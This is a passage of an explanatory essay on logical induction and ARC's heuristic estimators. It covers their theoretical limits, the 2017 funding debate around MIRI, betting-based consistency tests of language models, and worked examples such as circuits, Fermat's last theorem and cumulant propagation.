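Someone who wanted to know whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture) would concentrate on statements that might imply or refute it. A logical inductor can't do this, because it refines its prices for all sentences together as new traders and new proofs arrive, and Garrabrant and colleagues see no obvious way to steer it. They describe, as pure speculation, a second program that would decide how to use limited computing time. It could use a partly trained logical inductor to predict which facts are likely to bear on the conjecture, and train the inductor further when that seemed worthwhile.

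Someone examining an AI system has a particular question about it, such as how often it will give a dangerous answer to a certain kind of request. A logical inductor handles that question as one sentence in an infinite list, with no more priority than a sentence about the millionth prime number. For mathematicians studying ideal reasoning, the inability to prioritize a chosen question is one missing feature among several, but a tool needs that ability.

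### No deadlines

A user of a logical inductor would also want to know when to start trusting its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long each day's prices take to compute and how many days the prices take to settle, but leave the details as an open problem. They do prove one limit that applies to every logical inductor.

Suppose a program could calculate deadlines. Given a sentence $\phi$ and a margin such as one cent, it would name a day after which the price of $\phi$ is always within that margin of a dollar, provided that $\phi$ is a theorem. Such a program could be used to find out whether any sentence at all is a theorem, by running two searches side by side:

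1. Look for a proof of $\phi$.
2. Try smaller and smaller margins, and look for a day after the deadline on which the price of $\phi$ is still outside the margin.

If $\phi$ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds, and the price never misses a deadline. If $\phi$ is not a theorem, its price settles below a dollar, by the Non-Dogmatism theorem, so it misses its deadline for a small enough margin, and the search for a missed deadline succeeds. Exactly one search therefore ends, and we can tell from which one whether $\phi$ is a theorem. No program can do this for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

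The proof rules out a general formula for how long a user must wait, but deadlines could still exist for a limited class of sentences, such as claims about programs that are certain to stop within a known time.

### Changing any finite number of days

A further theorem, *Closure under Finite Perturbations*, shows that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it by taking a logical inductor and setting every price to zero on the 23rd day. The altered market is still a logical inductor, even though it gives 1 + 1 = 2 a probability of zero on that day.

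The logical induction criterion permits a few days of terrible prices. Roughly, this is because a trader's order on any single day is finite, so the trader can win only a finite amount on those days, and the criterion rules out only unlimited winnings.

Someone could replace the first trillion days of a logical inductor's prices with 50 cents for every sentence, and all the theorems about calibration, coherence and self-knowledge would still apply, because they concern only what happens eventually. The logical induction criterion therefore allows any finite set of predictions, however foolish. Nobody could confirm that a system is a logical inductor by watching it, because a system with an excellent record up to today may set terrible prices every day from tomorrow on.

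Suppose an engineer has a proof that a program is a logical inductor, and on day 1,000 the program assigns a 2% probability to a piece of control software crashing. The proof gives no reason to trust that number, since another logical inductor would have assigned 98% on the same day.

Many useful statistical methods have guarantees of this kind. Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it approaches the right value as the amount of data grows without limit, and changing its first million answers would not affect its consistency. They can use such estimators because they usually also know other things about them, such as a bound on the likely error for a given amount of data, or how they have performed on problems with known answers.

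The logical induction criterion does not determine the prices on any given day, but a particular algorithm with its lists filled in produces definite prices, which someone could test or analyse. Any trust in those prices would have to come from the tests or from new theorems about that algorithm, because the existing analysis gives only limits like $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. The criterion covers every efficient trader in the long run, which is why the algorithm is so slow, and it guarantees nothing by any date, however long the algorithm has been running.

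### What funders expected in 2017

Logical induction nevertheless brought MIRI a great deal of money. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $500,000 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. In 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The most important new fact was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

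After weighing its technical advisers' opinions and arguments, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, on balance, that the research would be useful. But the review strengthened the case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy also said that it would not normally make a grant of this size because of one such review, and that MIRI's history and thoughtfulness about AI risk were also reasons for the grant. The grant was a bet on an unlikely but large success, so the absence of a tool ten years later doesn't show that it was foolish.

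Critics objected to how the funder had reached its decision. The new grant was more than seven times the size of the old one but came with a much shorter explanation, and the funder relied on one anonymous reviewer where a public funding agency would have used a panel. The critics also complained that the logical induction paper had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The funder replied that it did not have permission to reveal the reviewer's identity or reasoning. The criticism has some merit, because outsiders could not judge the reviewer's argument without reading it.

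The complaint about publication matters less here, since a journal's referees would have checked the proofs, not whether anyone could use the result. The complaint also leaves out a shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which calls the criterion "gratifyingly strong" and "also feasible". "Feasible" here means only that some computable sequence of beliefs provably satisfies the criterion, and an algorithm that computes such a sequence can still take longer than the age of the universe to set one day's prices.

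Earlier in 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had estimated about a 25% chance that the kind of research MIRI called "highly reliable agent design" would apply to early advanced AI systems. His estimate covered the whole field, which included logical uncertainty, decision theory, ideal induction and the question of how a system could trust its more powerful successors.

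His estimates of how much it would help were lower. If the research reached maturity and little other work was done on aligning AI, he gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems. He lowered this to about 10% after taking other research into account. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

Dewey had looked for cases where someone had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He had found none, even for Solomonoff's much older theory of ideal prediction. From the literature and conversations with researchers, he concluded that it would be extremely difficult to relate modern machine learning to such axioms. Describing a neural network as an approximation of an ideal predictor, for example, might not help anyone understand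 how the network works or when it will fail. He also suspected that practical approximations would lose most of the properties that made the ideal theory attractive, though he had gathered no evidence for this. For logical induction, the finite perturbation theorem gives his suspicion some support, because any program that people run will stop after finitely many days, and the criterion does not constrain what the program does on those days.

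He also thought it was a bad sign that few AI researchers were enthusiastic, but he was less sure how to interpret this. MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style, and he believed philosophers had neglected its good work on decision theory for such reasons.

Soares disagreed about what would make the research valuable. He expected a good formal model of logical uncertainty to guide designers generally, as Bayesian ideas already guide people in machine learning, and said MIRI was not studying the subject to prevent one particular failure. He also warned that small early mistakes can be hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and decades later this was still a major source of security flaws.

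This is a reason to value the theory even if nobody ever runs it, and Dewey partly accepted this reason. Few others were likely to pay for such work, so he wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of it even at a 10% chance of success. He was undecided whether MIRI should do more of it.

### What people have done with it

Most of the later work has also been theoretical. In his sequence of posts *Implications of Logical Induction*, Abram Demski tries to make the theory's consequences intuitive and, more speculatively, uses it to question basic principles of probability and decision-making. Oesterheld and others have built on logical induction in a theory of bounded inductive rationality, and Kosoy has built on it in work on incomplete models. All of this work draws on the criterion and its theorems and can be done without running the algorithm.

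Theoretical work has also exposed difficulties in using logical inductors to make decisions. A logical inductor only assigns probabilities, so an agent needs another rule to turn them into choices. Garrabrant pointed out that such an agent may take a five-dollar bill when it could have had a ten, and can keep doing so forever if the algorithm lists its traders in an unlucky order. Other theorists see something useful in this dependence on order. They suggest that the order works like a built-in preference, and that an agent's actions might be understood as beliefs that come true because the agent holds them. They also acknowledge that the algorithm is far too slow to be practical.

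People have implemented the algorithm, but as a teaching aid. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a small package that accompanies a guide for software engineers and favors simplicity over efficiency. The user supplies a trading algorithm with each observation, which avoids the endless list of traders. The package's example feeds in two observations and prints a few probabilities. After one observation, the program gives probability 1 to "the sky is blue" and probability 0 to "the sky is blue or the sky is green", although the first sentence implies the second. After the other observation, the two probabilities are swapped. This need not be a bug, because a correct logical inductor may assign any probabilities on its first two days.

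Nobody has reported using the algorithm to learn anything about a deployed AI system. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a more modest experiment, which would take a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders, then use ordinary approximation methods such as gradient descent to find prices that roughly satisfied all the traders. They wrote that testing was still needed to determine whether the result would be good at respecting logical patterns.

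### Betting against language models

Recent work on language models comes closer to that experiment. It generally treats a model's stated probabilities as prices and measures how much money a clever bettor could make. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes ArbitrageForecaster, a method that corrects inconsistent answers. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance under one wording of a question and an 80% chance under another. The method averages the log-odds of the two answers (the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and replaces both answers with the corresponding probability, about 71%. This improves the model's total score under the usual logarithmic scoring rule by about 0.05, whether or not the event happens. The size of this guaranteed improvement therefore measures how inconsistent the original answers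 were.

Like the trader that compared $\phi$ with "not not $\phi$", the ArbitrageForecaster can make this correction without knowing the right answer. But it works on a few related questions at one moment, and needs no list of all efficient traders and no infinite sequence of days. The corrections also carry a weaker guarantee than one might hope. For most kinds of inconsistency, the method has to generate additional related questions, and testing it on those same questions would be cheating.

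In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used betting only to measure inconsistency in 15 existing models, some openly available and some proprietary. They gave each model 60 days of a share's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a fresh session so the model could not see its other answers. They then used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit.

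In one unusually bad case, a model gave a probability of 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a share in each separate outcome and sells a third of a share in the combined one makes about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever happens. The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B, the model Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely, and about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase the inconsistency tenfold. The models differed far less in accuracy than in consistency, though the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate.

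This procedure is a tool in the narrow sense, but it does not come from logical induction. Andrews and Sarkar base it on Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when no set of bets guarantees a profit. They also chose events whose logical relationships they knew in advance. For example, a small move is either a small rise or a small fall, so the computer can list all the possible outcomes. The measurement works because it leaves out the much harder case that logical induction addresses, in which nobody has yet worked out how the sentences are related.

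*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) borrows most directly from logical induction, which it credits with anticipating its central idea. It replaces all efficient traders with traders who may bet on at most $k$ related claims at a time. A trader limited to two claims can compare a statement with its negation, or two wordings of the same question. With three, it can also check whether a model's confidence in "A and B" fits its confidence in A and in B. For a fixed $k$, a computer can quickly check whether any such trader can guarantee a profit. Checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

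Dragonevskiy also argues that making models larger won't solve the problem by itself. If the training data comes from two authors who disagree about a claim and write in different styles, a model that predicts their text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 70% when the question resembles one author's style and 30% when it resembles the other's. Both answers correctly predict what each author would write, but a user's style is no evidence about the claim, and someone who buys a $1 bet on it for 30 cents and sells it for 70 makes 40 cents for certain. Ordinary training never compares the two answers, so it doesn't push the model to make them consistent.

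The experiments used small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Before training, bets on negations and on differently worded questions could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per unit staked. Training a model against the best available bettor made bets on negations about a hundred times less profitable, but half of the runs ended with uninformative answers. Consistency alone doesn't prevent this, because a model that gives 50% to every statement and to every negation offers no guaranteed profit on negations. Adding a penalty for poor calibration solved the problem without reducing the model's accuracy on its tasks.

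The 7-billion-parameter model became almost perfectly consistent, but it was also almost completely certain of its answers to most questions, and Dragonevskiy attributes part of the improvement in consistency to this overconfidence. The training did nothing to stop models from stating false facts. These experiments borrow the idea of a reasoner facing limited traders, but they do not use the logical induction algorithm, and none of the theorems about logical inductors applies to the trained models.

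## What a heuristic estimator is

A heuristic estimator would take a precisely defined quantity, along with any arguments someone had found about it, and return a best estimate. Nobody can give a logical inductor a particular question or an argument that bears on the answer. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) introduced the idea of a heuristic estimator in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, while working at ARC, and asked whether a good one exists. They started from a rule that mathematicians and physicists already use, mostly without stating it.

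### The presumption of independence

Suppose someone has estimates of two quantities, $X$ and $Y$, and wants to estimate the average of their product. If they know of no connection between the two, they can multiply the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

For events, this means multiplying probabilities. Christiano and colleagues call the rule the presumption of independence. It is only a presumption, because anyone who later notices a connection between $X$ and $Y$ should revise the estimate. The mathematician Terence Tao had described the rule in almost the same form in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues added the question of whether a program could apply it.

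For example, SHA-256 is a cryptographic function whose output is a string of 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input produce an output of all zeros? Nobody can try all $2^{256}$ inputs. But if each output bit is 0 half the time and the bits have nothing to do with each other, a given input produces all zeros with probability $2^{-256}$. If different inputs also have nothing to do with each other, the chance that at least one of them works is

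$$1 - \big(1 - 2^{-256}\big)^{2^{256}} \approx 1 - \tfrac{1}{e} \approx 63\%.$$

The same reasoning works in physics. Suppose 15 balls start at random places on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. What is the chance that most of them are on the left half after 20 seconds? An exact calculation would have to track the joint distribution of 60 numbers, two for each ball's position and two for its velocity. Treating the balls as independent reduces this to the four numbers that describe a single ball. Each ball has an almost exactly 50% chance of being on the left after 20 seconds, so the chance that most of them are is also about 50%. The calculation would take no longer for $10^{20}$ gas molecules.

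It overlooks the possibility that all the balls happen to start out moving almost straight up and down the table, so that they never cross the middle line. This is very unlikely, but after a long enough time it accounts for most of the small remaining bias towards the left.

Such estimates are therefore uncertain in two ways, and the probabilities express only one. The 63% accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that everyone has missed a connection. The reasoning that predicts infinitely many twin primes also predicts, with probability 100%, infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. That prediction is clearly wrong once someone notices that one number in each pair is even.

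### An estimator compared with a proof checker

A heuristic estimator always returns a numerical estimate, even before it has received any arguments. A proof checker, by contrast, is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a supposed proof of it, and accepts the statement if the proof is valid. If the proof is invalid, the checker gives no result, however plausible the statement may be. One valid proof settles a question, but heuristic arguments can support different estimates, so a heuristic estimator must also be able to accept several arguments at once and combine them.

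Like a proof checker, an estimator doesn't have to find the arguments itself. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. With no information about the digits, the best guess for each is 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. If someone supplies a calculation showing that the first digit is 5, the estimate should rise to 90.5. The estimator should not then calculate the second digit itself, although that would be easy. Once it has been given all twenty calculations, its estimate is the exact sum, 78.

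### Correcting an estimate for a circuit

The simplest setting that Christiano and colleagues propose for studying estimators is the Boolean circuit, a network of gates that combine bits. The task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. Their example has three input bits, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. The following wiring gives all the values they report:

1. $s$ is 1 if exactly one of $z_1$ and $z_3$ is 1.
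2. $u$ is 1 if at least one of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is 1, and $v$ is 1 if at least one of $z_2$ and $z_3$ is 1.
3. $a$ is 1 if $s$ and $u$ are both 1, and $b$ is 1 if $s$ and $v$ are both 1.
4. The output is 1 if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1.

Now treat the inputs of every gate as independent. Then $s$ is 1 with probability 1/2, $u$ and $v$ each with probability 3/4, and $a$ and $b$ each with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The estimate for the output is

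$$\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac58 + \tfrac58\cdot\tfrac38 = \tfrac{30}{64} \approx 47\%.$$

Only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), make the circuit output 1, so the true probability is 2/8, or 25%.

The error comes entirely from the last step. The value 3/8 is exact for both $a$ and $b$, but both depend on $s$, so they tend to be 1 together, and the output is 1 only when they differ.

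Suppose we give the estimator an argument based on this shared input. The output can be 1 only if $s$ is 1 and $u$ and $v$ differ. If the estimator still treats $u$ and $v$ as independent, they differ with probability 3/8, and the new estimate is 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16. This is closer to the true value, but now too low. A second argument can use the fact that when $s$ is 1, one of $z_1$ and $z_3$ is 1, so one of $u$ and $v$ is 1 and the other equals $z_2$. They therefore differ exactly when $z_2$ is 0, which happens half the time. The estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is correct.

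A circuit with hundreds of input bits has too many possible inputs to check one by one. Suppose an argument shows that such a circuit outputs 1 only when $k$ apparently unrelated fair bits are all 1. The estimated probability that it outputs 1 should then be about $2^{-k}$, and should double if another argument shows that two of those bits are almost always equal. Running the circuit on random inputs wouldn't help much, because it would take about $2^{256}$ runs to tell a probability of $2^{-256}$ from one of $2^{-512}$.

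### Fermat's last theorem as a test

Fermat's last theorem states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. The proof, completed in the 1990s, is difficult, but a heuristic argument for the theorem takes only a few lines.

Fix $a$ and consider only values of $b$ up to $a$. Then $a^n + b^n$ lies between $a^n$ and $2a^n$. Of the $a^n$ whole numbers in that range, $a$ have the form $a^n + b^n$, and about $(\sqrt[n]{2}-1)\,a$ are perfect $n$th powers. If these two properties have nothing to do with each other, the expected number of solutions for this $a$ is about

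$$\frac{a \cdot (\sqrt[n]{2}-1)\,a}{a^n} = \frac{\sqrt[n]{2}-1}{a^{\,n-2}}.$$

Adding this up over all $a$ gives an infinite total for $n = 2$ and $n = 3$, and a small total for every larger $n$. Christiano and colleagues calculate that the chance that a solution exists is 2.8% for $n = 4$, 0.14% for $n = 5$, and 0.005% for all larger $n$ combined.

They then revise the figure for $n = 4$ as they notice more:

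- Of the 2.8%, about 0.5 points come from $a = 6$. The only fourth power in the relevant range is $7^4 = 2401$, and $2401 - 6^4 = 1105$ is not a fourth power, so there is no solution with $a = 6$. The estimate falls to 2.3%.
- Multiplying $a$, $b$ and $c$ by the same number turns one solution into another. Solutions for different values of $a$ are therefore not independent, and allowing for this brings the estimate down to 1.4%.
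- Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range, which makes matches likelier and raises the estimate to 1.7%.
- Dividing a fourth power by 5 always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1. This raises the estimate to 2.2%.

None of these changes is large, and checking a modest number of small cases soon raises the probability that there are no solutions for any $n$ above 3 to 99.99%.

For $n = 3$ the method goes badly wrong. The expected number of solutions grows without limit, though very slowly, so the estimated chance of a solution is 100%. The expected number with $a$ and $b$ up to a million is about three. A search finds none, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time, so the result is suspicious but not conclusive.

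The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, in a less obvious way than multiplying everything by the same number. This makes the solutions for different values of $a$ much more closely connected than the estimate assumed. A careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 100% to 0%. Mathematicians noticed the identity centuries before anyone proved the full theorem, but it was hard to find, and nothing in the original estimate pointed to it.

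Such reversals seem to be unusual. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$ has no solutions either. Here the simple heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread, and it was Euler who was wrong. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is

$$95800^4 + 217519^4 + 414560^4 = 422481^4.$$

Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They guessed that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they had to judge for themselves which arguments were convincing.

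### Six properties

A formal standard would replace that judgement with a program. Write $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi)$ for the program's estimate of the quantity $X$ when it has received the set of arguments $\Pi$. Christiano and colleagues want it to have six properties:

1. *Constant expectations.* The estimate of a fixed number $c$ is that number: $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(c, \Pi) = c$.
2. *Linearity.* Estimates add up as averages do: $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(aX + bY, \Pi) = a\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi) + b\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y, \Pi)$.
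3. *Respect for proofs.* Anyone with a proof that $X \ge 0$ can turn it into an argument $\pi$ such that $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi) \ge 0$ for every set $\Pi$ that contains $\pi$.
4. *Independence of irrelevant arguments.* If $\pi$ has no bearing on $X$, adding it changes nothing: $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi \cup \{\pi\}) = \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi)$.
5. *Invariance to repetition and rearrangement.* If the lists $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and $\pi'_1, \dots, \pi'_m$ contain the same arguments, then $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) = \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi'_1, \dots, \pi'_m)$.
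6. *Presumption of independence.* If nothing in $\Pi$ suggests that $X$ and $Y$ are related, then $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(XY, \Pi) = \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi)\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y, \Pi)$.

Simple estimators fail these conditions. Consider a program that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Let $A$ and $B$ be two bits defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ is 1, so they add up to 1. The program has proofs only that each product lies between 0 and 1, so it estimates each at 1/2, for a total of 2. A sensible estimate would be 1/4 for each.

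Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they did not think the six were necessarily enough. An estimator should accept good arguments and reject spurious ones, and it is easy to write rules that are too permissive. For example, Harald Cramér modeled the primes as a random set that includes each whole number $x$ with probability $1/\ln x$. If an estimator let people prove any fact about the primes and then treat the primes as a random set for which that fact holds, they could reach any conclusion they liked by choosing the fact.

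The paper's main open problem is therefore more demanding than the list. Take an informal argument that $X$ is about $\mu$, in a case where experts would be astonished to see the estimate change much. There should be a formal version $\pi$ of the argument such that

$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \Pi) \approx \mu \quad \text{for every } \Pi \text{ that contains } \pi,$$

even if an opponent has chosen the other arguments in $\Pi$ to mislead. A program could cheat by storing the right answers to well-known examples, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a private set of test cases.

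### Valid arguments that mislead

The six properties do not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth. No estimator could meet that requirement. Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each either +1 or −1, and nobody knows which. The estimate of $A + B + C$ is 0. If someone then proves that $A = 1$, the estimate rises to 1. But if $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2, even though the proof was valid and the estimator handled it correctly.

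This is bad luck when the arguments are random, but a dishonest advocate can exploit it. If a sum has a hundred terms, half of them +1 and half −1, someone who calculates only the positive terms can raise the estimate from the correct value of 0 to 50.

Letting two advocates argue for opposite sides doesn't always help. Suppose each term is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that the terms average 0. The advocate for a high total raises the estimate by 2 with each term they reveal, while the opponent lowers it by only 1. Christiano and colleagues show that such a debate would drive the estimate to infinity for some infinite sums whose true value is finite.

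A user therefore needs to know how someone chose the arguments, since the estimator can't take that into account. Christiano and colleagues believed that the worst of these failures affect only badly behaved quantities, such as sums whose terms cancel delicately. They acknowledged that their goal would be impossible if subtler selection could cause similar trouble for ordinary quantities.

### Cumulant propagation

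"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" presents a method called cumulant propagation as its best attempt at an estimator. The method estimates the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies numbers, when the inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The crudest approach computes the average at each gate of the circuit in turn. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. For products, the method assumes the factors are independent and multiplies their averages. If a gate multiplies an input $z$ with average 0 by itself, the method gives 0 × 0 = 0, although the average of $z^2$ is 1.

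A better version also tracks the covariance of each pair of quantities, $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}[XY] - \mathbb{E}[X]\mathbb{E}[Y]$, which is the error from presuming that the pair is independent. For example, suppose a circuit computes $(z_1 + z_2)(1 + z_2)$. The two factors have averages of 0 and 1, so multiplying the averages gives 0. But both factors contain $z_2$, so their covariance is 1, and adding it gives the correct average, 1.

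Products of three quantities also require the third cumulant, $\kappa(X,Y,Z)$, which is what remains after accounting for averages and pairs. If the averages of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are $a$, $b$ and $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[XYZ] = abc + a\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) + c\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) + \kappa(X,Y,Z).$$

There are similar cumulants for groups of four, five and so on. A large circuit has too many groups to track, so the method tracks only some and sets the cumulants of all the others to zero. In this system an argument is a list of groups to track. An argument about a shared input, for example, would list the quantities that depend on it. Christiano and colleagues found that tracking more cumulants usually improved the estimates, but they published no figures.

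Unfortunately, setting unknown cumulants to zero can produce impossible answers. Pick a random digit and consider three events: it is a 1, it is a 2, and it is a 3. Each has probability 1/10. No two can happen together, so the covariance of each pair is 0 − 1/100 = −1/100. If the method tracks the pairs but not the group of three, its estimate of the probability that all three happen is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^3 + 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{10}\cdot\left(-\tfrac{1}{100}\right) = -\tfrac{2}{1000}.$$

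The true probability is 0, and no probability can be −0.2%. With other circuits, the estimates can exceed 1.

Christiano and colleagues connect this defect with a similar one. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1, the method has found that $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)$ are both 0.9, and it has not tracked $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$. It then estimates the average of $(X - 2Y + Z)^2$ at −1.2. This violates respect for proofs, since there is a very simple proof that squares are never negative. Cumulant propagation has the other five properties.

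Replacing every impossible estimate with the nearest possible one would throw away information and break linearity. In the example with $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, it is better to guess that the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. This guess assumes that the quantities are as random as the known covariances allow. A computer can make such guesses fairly quickly for pairs, but Christiano and colleagues knew no way to make them for larger groups without an exponential increase in running time.

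### What later theory achieved

In a chapter of a doctoral thesis, Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, returned to Boolean circuits and asked for only two properties. One was respect for proofs, extended to any proved linear inequality between the output probabilities of several circuits. The other was a form of linearity specific to circuits. If $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the circuit $C$ with one of its inputs fixed at 0 and at 1, then

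$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(C, \Pi) = \tfrac12\big(\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(C_0, \Pi) + \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(C_1, \Pi)\big).$$

Neyman found an algorithm that has both properties and runs in polynomial time. It collects all the inequalities that the arguments prove, adds the equations that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different inputs fixed, and uses a standard optimisation method to find numbers that satisfy them all. It then extends these numbers to circuits that don't appear in the arguments.

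With suitable arguments, the estimates can be informative. Neyman considered formulas made of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_5$", all of which must be true. Each clause is false for one in eight settings of its variables. A formula with $k$ clauses is true for an average of $(7/8)^k$ of all inputs, taken over every way of placing the "nots". This is about 51% when $k = 5$. Neyman improved on this estimate by adding a correction for each variable, based on where the formula negates that variable. Among 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, the corrected estimates accounted for 78% of the variation in the actual fraction of inputs that make each formula true. The general algorithm produces the same estimates when it receives the corresponding proofs.

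But when the arguments leave many answers open, the algorithm may choose any of them, and Neyman calls its estimates "in some sense arbitrary". The seemingly more principled rule of choosing the centre of the range of possible answers breaks another of the six properties. Given three circuits about which nothing is known, this rule estimates each output probability at 1/2. Adding a fourth circuit that outputs 1 when the other three all do, along with the inequalities that any such circuit must satisfy, raises each of these estimates to 14/25, even though the additions give no information about the first three circuits.

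Neyman also proved that an estimator with the same two properties can't run in polynomial time if it always returns probabilities between 0 and 1, unless P = PP. If that were true, computers could efficiently count the solutions to a huge range of puzzles. It would also imply the more famous P = NP, and almost no computer scientist believes either equation.

The proof uses a circuit that evaluates a formula with $k$ clauses, where the positions of the "nots" are themselves inputs. The estimator receives a short proof that the circuit outputs 1 on exactly $(7/8)^k$ of its inputs. For each clause, it also receives eight short proofs, one for each way of making the clause false, that the circuit then always outputs 0. The rest follows in three steps:

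1. For each way of making a clause false, linearity requires the estimates for the individual inputs concerned to average 0. None of them can be negative, so all of them are 0.
2. The estimate for every other input is at most 1. But the estimates for all inputs together must average $(7/8)^k$, which is exactly the fraction of inputs that make the formula true. So each of these other estimates must be exactly 1.
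3. The estimator is therefore right about every single input. By linearity, it is also exactly right about the fraction of inputs that satisfy any particular formula, which amounts to counting that formula's solutions.

The theorem shows that any efficient estimator with Neyman's two properties must sometimes return impossible probabilities, so the problem is not limited to cumulant propagation. It doesn't show that the six properties from 2022 are incompatible. Those properties require an estimate to be in range only when someone has supplied a proof for that particular circuit, and they don't include Neyman's special form of linearity.

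Later in 2024, Christiano and colleagues looked for another property that might distinguish good estimators. They proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, an idea they took from the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. One way to make this precise is to require that the errors average to zero over a family of similar problems and be uncorrelated with the simpler estimates that went into the answer. They tested this version on the problem of merging several arguments into one estimate.

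One of their test cases was the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is the sum of all the products formed by taking one number from each row, all from different columns. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Nobody knows an efficient way to calculate it for large tables, but the presumption of independence gives several estimates. Multiplying the row averages, 1.5 and 3.5, by the number of products, 2, gives 10.5. Doing the same with the column averages gives 12, and using the average of the whole table for each row gives 12.5. An estimator then needs a way to combine these estimates. For a similar problem in 2022, Christiano and colleagues had multiplied two such estimates and divided by the cruder third one, which here gives 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08.

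Linear regression, a standard way of combining predictions, meets the new requirement but sometimes gives a negative permanent for a table of positive numbers, which is impossible. A method based on multiplication avoids this error but doesn't meet the requirement. In a second test case, calculating the exact weights for a linear combination was at least as hard as the counting problem in Neyman's proof, although approximate weights could be calculated under some conditions. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this version of the idea was unlikely to succeed, and still called a heuristic estimator "hypothetical".

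The 2022 problem appears to remain unsolved in late 2026. No published estimator seems to have all six properties, and there seems to be no proof that one is impossible. Neither result could be fully rigorous yet, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that two quantities are related. Researchers have made more progress on narrower problems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which credits the 2022 paper with posing the general question, gives a method for one class of neural networks with random weights.

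## What the two theories share and where they part

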